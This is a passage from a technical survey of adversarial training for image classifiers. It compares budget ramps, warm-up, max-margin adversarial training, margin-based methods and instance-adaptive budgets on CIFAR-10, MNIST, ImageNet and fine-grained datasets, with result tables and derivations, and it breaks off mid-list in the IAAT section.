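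Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found a similar failure on MNIST. With fixed budgets above about 0.35, the adversarial loss hardly fell even on the training images, and changing the architecture, optimizer or learning rate made little difference. Raising the budget by 0.01 each epoch fixed this. The resulting model had 98% clean accuracy and 91% accuracy under 200-step PGD at 0.4, compared with 15% for a model trained at 0.3. Some of the robustness at 0.4 may be undesirable, since Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes of this size can turn one digit into another.

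Training at a large fixed budget can succeed on MNIST. Liu and colleagues trained a small network at a fixed 0.4 and measured about 80% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 83% after a linear or cosine ramp. The ramps also worked over a wider range of learning rates, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget had no similar benefit. Square Attack was stronger than the gradient-based attacks on all these MNIST models, which suggests some gradient masking. A combination of attacks might therefore lower the scores further.

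On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential ramps in several settings, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. This seems to contradict the success of PGDLS, although the two papers may partly differ in what they count as success, since PGDLS had no useful accuracy at 24/255 either. Shaeiri and colleagues succeeded when they started from an already robust model and raised the budget in a single jump. They trained a ResNet-50 at 8/255, then for only five more epochs at a larger budget, and tested it with 200-step PGD.

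| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Starting from an ordinary, non-robust model did not help, so the benefit came from the robustness the network had already gained and not just from its ability to recognize the classes.

Their experiments also show that gradually increasing the budget can produce a model that only looks robust. On MNIST, they raised the budget from 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. The model still had 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. A search with 1,000 smaller steps lowered that to 30%, and following the actual gradient instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The same stronger attacks did not noticeably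 reduce the accuracy of the model trained up to 0.4.

### Ordinary budgets

A ramp seems to make almost no difference for an ordinary convolutional network at 8/255. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and raised the budget linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20.

| Warm-up | Clean | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| 10 epochs | 82.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% |
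| 15 epochs | 82.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |
| 20 epochs | 82.8% | 53.6% | 48.5% |

Other training settings matter far more. For example, a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points.

Liu and colleagues did find a small gain from ramping for the same type of network, dataset and budget. Under AutoAttack's adaptive PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 42.7% with a fixed budget, 43.8% with a cosine ramp and 44.3% with a linear ramp. Clean accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%. They tested the final model after 200 epochs, whereas Pang and colleagues tested the version that did best under PGD. Robust overfitting may therefore have lowered all of Liu and colleagues' scores, and the linear ramp may have gained its 1.6 points by reducing it. For a VGG network, the linear ramp raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to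 76.4% but left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

The periodic schedule looks much better mainly because it combines three models. An ensemble of three ResNet-18s trained at a fixed budget reached 49.0% under the stronger of the two adaptive PGD attacks. Scheduling the budget raised this to 49.3% with a linear schedule and 49.5% with a cosine schedule.

Vision transformers can gain more from warm-up. They divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, without a convolutional network's built-in preference for nearby pixels. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) noticed that a small transformer, XCiT-N12, struggled in its first few epochs at a fixed budget of 4/255. They varied the length of a linear warm-up, using 100 ImageNet classes and the adaptive PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss.

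| Warm-up | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 30.5% |
| 5 epochs | 52.0% | 32.9% |
| 10 epochs | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| 20 epochs | 56.1% | 34.9% |
| 30 epochs | 56.1% | 34.5% |

A 20-epoch warm-up adds 7.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 points of robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that transformers need an easier start because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

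The gain was much smaller for a larger transformer, XCiT-S12, trained on the whole of ImageNet. A ten-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 71.7% to 72.0% and AutoAttack accuracy from 28.7% to 29.4%. Milder data augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as blending two of them) then raised AutoAttack accuracy by another 9.4 points, and a larger weight decay added three more. Network size and the amount of data both changed between the two experiments, so either could explain why the warm-up mattered less. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation whether or not the budget had a warm-up.

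### Fewer attack steps

Ramps may also allow training attacks with fewer steps. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses two attack steps instead of ten, raises the budget linearly and lowers the learning rate as the budget grows. It also averages the weights over training and, like its baseline, trains against small harmful changes to them. With a fixed budget, two-step training lost both clean and robust accuracy, particularly when the budget was large, and its robustness declined towards the end. With the ramp, the last and best epochs differed by less than 0.1 points.

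For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ramped two-step method had 82.4% clean accuracy and 49.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and took 95 seconds per epoch. Ten-step training with the same loss and a fixed budget had 80.5% and 49.9%, and took 228 seconds per epoch. On CIFAR-100, the two-step method was ahead by 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

Because the method changes several things at once, these figures do not show how much the ramp contributes. The lower learning rate probably matters too. In a separate test, the researchers took a network that had reached 7.25/255 and trained it at 7.5/255 with single-step attacks. Lower learning rates delayed gradient masking.

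### Fine-tuning ordinary pretrained models

The largest reported gains come from fine-tuning pretrained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues took six networks pretrained without adversarial training and fine-tuned each on five datasets. Two of the networks were vision transformers (ViT and Swin), two were convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50), and the other two, one of each type, had been pretrained to match images with text. The datasets cover 100 aircraft variants, 196 car models, 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, and 257 varied kinds of object (Caltech).

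Training ran for 50 epochs with seven-step adaptive PGD, and testing used ten steps. The table gives averages over the six backbones, with the fixed-budget result before each arrow and the two-hinge ramp result after it.

| Dataset | Clean, target 4/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Clean, target 8/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% → 69.2% | 3.5% → 29.8% | 2.6% → 64.8% | 1.8% → 20.5% |
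| Cars | 25.7% → 82.4% | 14.2% → 45.3% | 4.7% → 77.3% | 2.5% → 28.5% |
| Birds | 47.2% → 77.4% | 23.6% → 34.6% | 19.5% → 70.2% | 5.3% → 17.4% |
| Dogs | 46.0% → 70.8% | 18.8% → 21.5% | 20.0% → 59.0% | 5.7% → 8.6% |
| Caltech | 65.4% → 81.0% | 43.0% → 48.9% | 50.4% → 75.5% | 25.7% → 33.6% |

For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Clean accuracy and expected robustness improved in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at both targets.

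The fixed budget still gives higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations at 4/255. All nine involve Caltech, birds or dogs, where fixed-budget training had already adapted reasonably well. The lead is often below one point, but it reaches about five points for ConvNeXt on dogs and ResNet-50 on Caltech. In these cases the ramp lowers robust accuracy somewhat but greatly increases clean accuracy. At 8/255 the fixed budget is ahead in only three combinations, one of them by 0.03 points.

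The large gains hold up under AutoAttack. Swin trained with the ramp kept 31.4% accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255, compared with 3.3% with a fixed budget, and 42.0% on Cars, compared with 29.9%. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on these two datasets, so the smaller differences on the other datasets are less certain.

### Delayed task adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning begins to improve accuracy in the first epoch. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially at a fixed budget of 4/255, accuracy on held-out images stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on Cars and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. They call this delayed task adaptation. A network that starts learning at epoch 30 of 50 has little time left to improve, and larger budgets caused longer delays.

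The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. A hard dataset or a large budget could produce both, so the correlation alone does not show that the delay lowers accuracy.

In the loss curves for Swin on Cars, the adversarial loss barely fell for about 20 epochs at a fixed budget, and the clean loss stayed nearly equal to it. A network whose output hardly depends on its input would be expected to show this pattern, and Liu and colleagues found networks getting stuck near that state. With the ramp, the clean loss fell quickly while the network trained on unaltered images, and the adversarial loss rose. As the budget grew, the adversarial loss came back down and the clean loss rose only slightly. By about epoch 37, the adversarial loss was comparable to that of the fixed-budget run, but the clean loss was much lower.

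Ngnawé and colleagues chose the hinges from the most severe case, Swin on Aircraft. They started the ramp at epoch 12 because ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11. The second hinge, epoch 37, was roughly when fixed-budget training began to adapt on average.

They also tested an automatic version that starts raising the budget when validation accuracy levels off and reaches the target at the end of training. On Cars at 4/255, it gave Swin 84.2% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the fixed hinges. The automatic version avoids choosing T₁ but leaves no epochs at the full budget.

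Every run lasted 50 epochs, so the fixed-budget networks might catch up if trained for longer. The learning rate is a less likely explanation for their worse results, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned it for the fixed budget and reused it for the ramp. But each search lasted only 30 minutes and may have missed a rate at which fixed-budget training works.

### Whether a ramp is only a smaller average budget

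A ramp lowers the average training budget, and smaller budgets generally give higher clean accuracy. With hinges at epochs 12 and 37, the average is about half the target. The gains in clean accuracy might therefore come entirely from the lower average, rather than from the order in which the network sees small and large perturbations.

We can test this using the experiments Ngnawé and colleagues ran with other hinges. The next table shows results for Swin on Cars with a target of 4/255. The average budget follows from the hinges, and the random schedule draws a new budget between zero and the target for each epoch.

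| Schedule | Average budget, share of target | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Ramp, epochs 0 to 30 | 70% | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| Ramp, epochs 5 to 25 | 70% | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Ramp, epochs 12 to 37 | 51% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Ramp, epochs 0 to 50 | 50% | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Random | 50% | 70.9% | 35.3% |
| Zero, then full from epoch 25 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
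| Ramp, epochs 25 to 50 | 25% | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Four of these schedules average about half the target, yet their clean accuracy ranges from 0.8% to 84.7%, so the order matters. Switching straight from zero to the full budget destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered. A switch at epoch 12 failed in the same way. A switch at epoch 5 gave 64.2% clean accuracy at a target of 4/255, but only 4.2% at 8/255.

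The failed switches also show that the network needed to train at intermediate budgets even after it had learned the task. By epoch 25 it could already recognize cars, and it had half the run left to train at the full budget, but it still failed. Consistent with this, Shaeiri and colleagues could not train at large budgets when they started from an ordinary model.

Random budgets, which can be large in the first few epochs, did much worse than the ramp on harder tasks. On Aircraft at 4/255, Swin reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the ramp. For the convolutional image-text backbone on Cars, clean accuracy was 8.1% with random budgets and 90.9% with the ramp.

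A ramp up to 8/255 and a fixed budget of 4/255 have roughly the same average budget, so comparing them is another way to control for the average. For Swin on Aircraft, the ramp gave 69.2% clean accuracy and 22.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. The fixed budget gave 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 4.8%.

On easier tasks, however, the average budget may explain most of the effect. For ResNet-50 on Caltech at 4/255, a fixed budget gave 67.5% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy. Random budgets gave 75.0% and 34.7%, and the ramp gave almost the same, 76.6% and 34.7%. Fine-tuning the same network with a ramp to 8/255 gave 67.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as a fixed budget of 4/255. Here the network could learn at the full budget from early on, and the ramp mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

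The choice of hinges also trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. In the table, a ramp from epoch 5 to 25 gives 3.6 points less clean accuracy and 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the published setting. The two ramps that end at the last epoch are worse than the published setting on both measures. Their robust accuracy is probably lower because the network spends almost no time training at the target budget.

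### Backbones that are already robust

A ramp can do harm if the pretrained network has already had adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned robust versions of four of the backbones and found that the ramp still raised clean accuracy but often lowered robust accuracy. These are the results at 4/255:

| Robust backbone and dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, ramp | Robust, fixed | Robust, ramp |
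|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 74.0% | 77.2% | 56.5% | 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 78.3% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 86.1% | 88.4% | 68.4% | 63.9% |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech | 85.2% | 87.9% | 67.1% | 66.9% |

The loss is largest on Aircraft, where the robust ConvNeXt's expected robustness at a target of 8/255 also fell, from 62.2% to 57.1%. A probable cause is that training starts with twelve epochs on unaltered images, during which nothing in the objective preserves the network's initial robustness. A ramp that starts from a positive budget might preserve more of it.

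If a robust backbone is available, training it with a fixed budget can work much better than training an ordinary one with a ramp. On Aircraft at 4/255, the robust Swin with a fixed budget and the ordinary Swin with a ramp have almost the same clean accuracy (74.0% and 73.8%), but their robust accuracies are 56.5% and 32.0%.

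## Max-margin adversarial training

A ramp gives every training image the same budget at any point in training, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Ding and colleagues, who also tested fixed budgets and ramps, developed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which sets each image's budget to its current margin, so the attack moves the image just far enough to reach the boundary.

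### The margin as a training objective

For an image x with label y, a network gives each class j a score f_j(x), also known as a logit. The logit margin loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct one:

$$L^{\mathrm{LM}}_\theta(x,y)=\max_{j\ne y} f_j(x)-f_y(x)$$

It is negative when the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. The margin is the size of the smallest change that brings it up to zero:

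$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad L^{\mathrm{LM}}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\ge 0$$

The change that achieves this minimum, δ*, is the shortest successful perturbation. A misclassified image needs no change, so its margin is zero.

MMA training treats correctly classified images (the set S⁺) and misclassified ones (S⁻) differently:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;c\sum_{j\in S^-}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

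J is an ordinary classification loss, and c balances the two sums. The threshold d_max limits how far training pushes each margin. With d_max at 32 brightness levels, an image with a margin of 5 contributes 27 to the first sum, and an image with a margin of 40 contributes nothing. The network has to classify an image correctly before training can widen its margin.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary widens the margin

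Minimizing this objective by gradient descent requires knowing how the margin changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the weight update in ordinary adversarial training, does not apply here because it requires a fixed set of permitted perturbations, and the set of successful perturbations depends on the weights.

Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small weight update that lowers the loss at δ* increases the margin. For example, suppose an attacker can change an image in only one direction, and a change of δ brightness levels gives a loss of 0.5δ − 2. The loss reaches zero at δ = 4, so the margin is 4. If a weight update lowers the loss at δ = 4 to −0.5 without changing the slope, the attacker needs a change of 5 levels to bring the loss back to zero, so the margin increases to 5.

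The general proof for smooth losses follows the same idea. As the weights change, δ* moves so that the loss at δ* stays at zero. Because δ* is the shortest change that reaches the boundary, the loss cannot rise in a direction that leaves its length the same, or a shorter change would also work. Combining these two conditions gives

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y)=-a\,\nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta),\qquad a>0$$

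where L(δ, θ) is the logit margin loss after a change δ. For the l-2 norm, a is one divided by the slope of the loss at the boundary. The published formula omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text draws the right conclusion, that gradient descent on the loss is gradient ascent on the margin.

A second argument covers networks and norms that are not smooth everywhere, including most image networks and the l-infinity norm. Before the update, the highest loss among all changes no larger than the margin is zero. If the update pushes this maximum below zero, none of those changes can succeed, so the margin must have grown. Both arguments assume that δ* is unique. If two equally short changes reached the boundary, lowering the loss at only one of them would leave the other available to the attacker.

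### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at a budget ε that usually differs from the margin. In the one-dimensional example, the loss at ε = 8 is 2. The table compares two updates that both reduce that loss to 1.

| Loss as a function of δ | Loss at 8 | Margin | Change needed for a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 0.5δ − 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
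| First update: 0.5δ − 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Second update: 0.2δ − 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The two updates are equally good by the training objective, but the second shrinks the margin. It flattens the loss, which makes the image safer from very large changes but more vulnerable to small ones.

The last column is the quantity that a fixed budget does increase. Let ρ be the highest loss within ε before the update. Some change no larger than ε reaches ρ before the update. If the update lowers the highest loss within ε, then reaching ρ afterwards takes a change larger than ε. Ding and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three cases:

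- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero, and the change needed to reach ρ is the margin itself. Training increases the margin.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is at most zero. The loss reaches ρ no later than it reaches the boundary, so training increases a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is at least zero. The loss reaches ρ no earlier than it reaches the boundary, so training increases only an upper bound.

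As the second update shows, raising the upper bound does not guarantee a larger margin. With a large fixed budget, images near the boundary can therefore stay there while their training loss falls. This is the theoretical argument for PGDLS, which increases the budget linearly and made training work at 24/255, where it had otherwise failed.

A higher lower bound does not guarantee a wider margin either. With ε = 2, consider an update that changes the loss at perturbation size δ from 0.5δ − 2 to δ − 3.5. The loss at the budget falls from −1 to −1.5, and the lower bound, which is the perturbation size needed for a loss of −1, rises from 2 to 2.5. But the margin, which is the size at which the loss reaches zero, shrinks from 4 to 3.5. It cannot fall below ε, because the loss is still negative for every perturbation within the budget.

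The theorem holds exactly for the logit margin loss. For the cross-entropy loss, which most training uses, only the lower-bound result holds, and only approximately.

### Finding the boundary

The logit margin loss depends on a single wrong class, and its gradient jumps when a different wrong class takes the lead. Ding and colleagues found this unstable in practice and replaced it with the soft logit margin loss, which combines all the wrong scores:

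$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}}_\theta(x,y)=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j(x)}-f_y(x)$$

This loss is zero exactly when the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%. If a network gives a bird image a 44% probability of bird and 27% of deer, with the rest spread over other classes, it classifies the image correctly, but the soft loss is positive. The soft loss is never smaller than the original, and for ten classes the difference is at most log 9, about 2.2. A growing perturbation therefore reaches the soft boundary, where the soft loss is zero, before the true decision boundary, so the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the true margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the same direction as that of the soft loss, so the weight updates can use cross-entropy.

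Finding the exact δ* for a deep network is intractable. Adaptive-norm PGD (AN-PGD) approximates it by running PGD at a starting budget, then searching along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the soft loss crosses zero.

Suppose d_max is 12 levels and an image had a margin of 6 in the previous epoch. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 6 fail to change the prediction, so the boundary must be further out in this direction. The search covers lengths from 6 to 12.6, since the upper limit is 1.05 times d_max. If the crossing is at 8.3, bisection proceeds as follows:

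| Interval | Midpoint | Loss at the midpoint | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12.6 | 9.3 | positive | lower |
| 6 to 9.3 | 7.65 | negative | upper |
| 7.65 to 9.3 | 8.475 | positive | lower |
| 7.65 to 8.475 | 8.06 | negative | upper |

After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.01 levels wide. If PGD had succeeded at 6, the search would have covered lengths from 0 to 6 instead.

Bisection accurately locates the decision boundary only along the direction that PGD chose. The boundary may be closer in another direction, in which case AN-PGD overestimates the distance to it.

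### The training loop

Each pass through the data repeats these steps for every batch:

1. The network classifies the unaltered images, which separates the correct ones from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correct image, AN-PGD starts from the length stored in the previous epoch and finds a new δ*.
3. The program stores the new length as the starting budget for the next epoch.
4. If the length is below d_max, the altered image joins the adversarial batch.
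5. The program computes the cross-entropy loss on the misclassified images with weight 1, on the correct unaltered images with weight 1/3, and on the adversarial batch with weight 2/3.
6. The optimizer updates the weights once.

The original objective has no term for unaltered images that the network already classifies correctly. Ding and colleagues added one, the clean loss, because without it the loss became very flat around each image, which made δ* hard to find with PGD. With d_max at 32/255 and no clean loss, a CIFAR-10 model had 53.7% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but only 46.3% when the test also included adversarial examples made against other models. Adding the clean loss reduced this gap from 7.4 to 3.0 points.

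Surprisingly, the extra clean loss lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4% and slightly improved average robustness. The proposed explanation is that a steeper loss makes the training attacks stronger, so the model becomes more robust but loses some clean accuracy.

### Results under the original attacks

Ding and colleagues tracked the individual margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under l-2 attacks. They compared PGD training at a fixed budget of 2.5 with MMA training at d_max = 3. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD, compared with 20.4% with MMA. PGD training had also pushed some margins well past 2.5.

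This fits the theorem, but a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual 0.5 and is a weak baseline. Many of the tiny margins may also belong to misclassified images, since the two models got about 35% and 18% of test images wrong. A separate measurement on 1,000 test images includes better-chosen budgets. It used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful l-2 change.

| Training | Clean | Margin, 25th percentile | Margin, median | Margin, 75th percentile | Margin, mean |
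|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.4% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| PGD, 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| PGD, 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

PGD training with a budget of 1.0 and MMA training with d_max = 2 give almost the same results, and the PGD model has the wider margin at the 25th percentile. The main advantage of MMA training is that it is less sensitive to a poorly chosen setting. Raising d_max from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 7 points, while raising the PGD budget from 1 to 2.5 lowers it by nearly 19 points.

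The l-infinity results on CIFAR-10 show the same stability. The last column averages clean accuracy with robust accuracy at eight budgets up to 32/255, under the combined attacks described earlier.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 77.9% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 28.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
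| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

PGD training collapsed at a fixed budget of 24/255, but MMA training still worked with d_max at 32/255. The resulting model, MMA-32, appears to match PGD training at 8/255 on the standard test and to do much better at 16/255. Its lead of 0.7 points at 8/255 means little, because a second MMA-32 run with a different random seed scored 45.9%. TRADES scores higher on the average and at 8/255, although it used a larger network.

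On MNIST, per-example budgets did not improve on a linear ramp. A ramp to 0.45 gave 87.3% accuracy at a test budget of 0.4, compared with 85.2% for MMA training. Ding and colleagues suggest that the task is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

### The AutoAttack re-test

Croce and Hein tested two of the released CIFAR-10 models, whose clean accuracies match those of MMA-32 and the l-2 model with d_max = 1. The table compares them with the model that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255.

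| Attack | MMA-32, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | MMA l-2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 47.2% | 47.0% | 66.2% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy loss | 50.1% | 44.8% | 66.2% |
| Adaptive PGD, score ratio, aimed at each wrong class | 41.7% | 44.3% | 66.1% |
| FAB | 42.5% | 44.8% | 66.3% |
| Square Attack | 55.5% | 53.1% | 77.0% |
| AutoAttack | 41.4% | 44.0% | 66.1% |

MMA-32 loses 5.7 points and falls below the older model, while the l-2 model barely changes.

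The older model has a larger network, which could explain the 2.6-point difference at 8/255. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) removed that advantage in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* by training the same wide network with each method. Under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, MMA training scored 57.1% and standard adversarial training scored 56.1%. Under AutoAttack, MMA training scored 44.5% and standard adversarial training scored 51.9%.

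Results from the separate attacks help explain why the original tests missed this. On MMA-32, Croce and Hein measured 50.3% accuracy when the score-ratio attack could aim for any wrong class and 41.7% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn. The same change lowered the Mądry model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Untargeted PGD left MMA-32's accuracy near 50% with all three losses tried. An untargeted attack probably moves toward the wrong class that initially seems easiest to reach, even when another is easier.

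This is a form of gradient masking, which Ding and colleagues had checked for. They ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, on 100 images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed. But SPSA can also miss adversarial examples, as Square Attack did when it left MMA-32 with 55.5% accuracy. Adversarial examples transferred from other models were an earlier sign of masking, because they succeeded on about 6% of the images that had withstood direct PGD at 8/255.

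Flat loss surfaces may have hampered training as well as testing. AN-PGD relies on untargeted PGD, so if PGD follows a poor direction, the search overestimates the margin. This error might even exclude an image from the adversarial batch by making its margin seem to exceed d_max.

### Why the l-2 model held up

The norm may not be the main reason, because in the original tests, transferred examples exposed weaknesses in both norms when d_max and the evaluation budget were large.

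| MMA model | Evaluation budget | PGD alone | With transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, d_max = 12/255 | 8/255 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| l-infinity, d_max = 32/255 | 4/255 | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| l-infinity, d_max = 32/255 | 8/255 | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| l-infinity, d_max = 32/255 | 16/255 | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| l-2, d_max = 1 | 0.5 | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| l-2, d_max = 3 | 0.5 | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| l-2, d_max = 3 | 2.0 | 22.1% | 17.9% |

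Croce and Hein tested the l-2 model with the smallest of the three l-2 d_max settings and the l-infinity model with the largest of the three l-infinity settings. An l-2 budget of 0.5 is also an easier test for these models than an l-infinity budget of 8/255. It is closer in difficulty to 4/255, where MMA-32 shows little masking. A fairer comparison of the norms would run AutoAttack on the l-2 model with d_max = 3 at a budget of 1 or 2.

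The table also gives reason to doubt MMA-32's advantage at large budgets. At 16/255, transferred examples lowered its accuracy by 11 points, compared with 0.3 points for the model trained with PGD at 16/255. A stronger attack would probably lower MMA-32's accuracy further.

The MMA model's l-2 score is sound but ordinary. Under AutoAttack with an l-2 budget of 0.5, an early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues scored 67.7%. Its clean accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 88.0% for the MMA model.

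### The average margin and the smallest margins

MMA training increases the average margin, up to the cap at d_max, whereas a support vector machine, a classical method for finding a separating boundary, increases the smallest margin. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, present evidence that ordinary training of deep networks also increases the smallest margin but reduces the average. They attribute poor robustness to this decrease and propose a penalty that raises the average margin.

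Raising the average margin can still leave some images vulnerable. Suppose a boundary lies 3 units from a bird and 1 unit from a deer. Moving it one unit towards the bird makes both margins 2, which protects the deer better. But if d_max is at least 3, the move doesn't change the MMA objective, because the two margins still add up to 4.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu et al., 2023) introduces DyART, a method that prioritizes images with smaller margins. It starts from the speed of the decision boundary relative to each image, which is positive if the boundary is moving away and negative if it is approaching. Widening one image's margin can narrow another's, a problem called conflicting dynamics.

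Controlling this movement requires finding the nearest boundary point for each image. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), searching separately for the boundary with every wrong class would take too much computation on a dataset like CIFAR-100. DyART therefore uses a soft decision boundary, much as MMA training uses a soft loss, and one setting controls how closely the soft boundary follows the exact one.

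Xu and colleagues compared DyART with adversarial training on the same network and the same batch, so the margins were identical and only the speeds differed. On a partly robust network, DyART reduced the share of images with negative speeds in the three groups with the smallest margins. This supports the proposed mechanism, but a better direction at one point in training does not by itself show that the finished model is more robust.

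### Margins that are larger than necessary

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in *Reducing excessive margin to achieve a better accuracy vs. robustness trade-off* (2022) that adversarial training widens some margins more than robustness requires, and that the excess lowers clean accuracy. For example, if the test budget is 8/255, a margin of 9/255 is enough. Moving the boundary out to 20/255 does not improve robust accuracy at 8/255 and may cause the model to misclassify unaltered images of another class.

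*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that more training examples have excessive margins as the budget grows, especially examples near the boundary. It proposes pushing the boundary more gently to preserve more of an ordinary model's boundary. To stop the boundary from moving too far out, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli instead added helper examples that an attack has pushed further than usual and that have deliberately wrong labels. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), Hameed and Buesser added their own version of helper examples to methods that prevent robust overfitting, and clean accuracy rose without a loss of robust accuracy.

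The MMA results are consistent with wider margins reducing clean accuracy, which falls from 88.6% to 84.4% as d_max rises from 12/255 to 32/255. They also suggest that a fixed budget is a poor way to avoid excessive margins, because PGD training with a budget of 2.5 left some margins near zero while pushing others beyond the budget. The two lines of work disagree on when to stop widening a margin. MMA training continues until the margin reaches d_max, even if that is four times the test budget, whereas the excessive-margin argument is a reason to stop soon after the margin passes the test budget.

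Excess margins can also harm people affected by a model's decisions. A rejected loan applicant may seek algorithmic recourse, the smallest change in circumstances that would reverse the decision, and a wider margin makes that change larger. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) reports that larger fixed budgets are associated with larger required changes, while training with per-example budgets, including MMA training, improved robustness with little effect on the size of the change.

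## Finding each example's budget by trial attacks

MMA training searches for the decision boundary near every image in every epoch. Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) and customized adversarial training (CAT) instead store a budget for each training image and adjust it in small steps. The budget rises if an attack of roughly the stored size fails, and otherwise falls, stays the same or returns to zero, depending on the method.

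### How IAAT sets a budget

Balaji and colleagues would ideally give each image the largest budget whose ball contains no image of another class. Nobody knows that radius, so IAAT estimates it by attacking the model during training. Suppose an image had a budget of ε in the previous epoch. The program attacks it with PGD at ε + γ, where γ is a fixed step, and picks a candidate budget:

- If the attack at ε + γ fails, the candidate is ε + γ.
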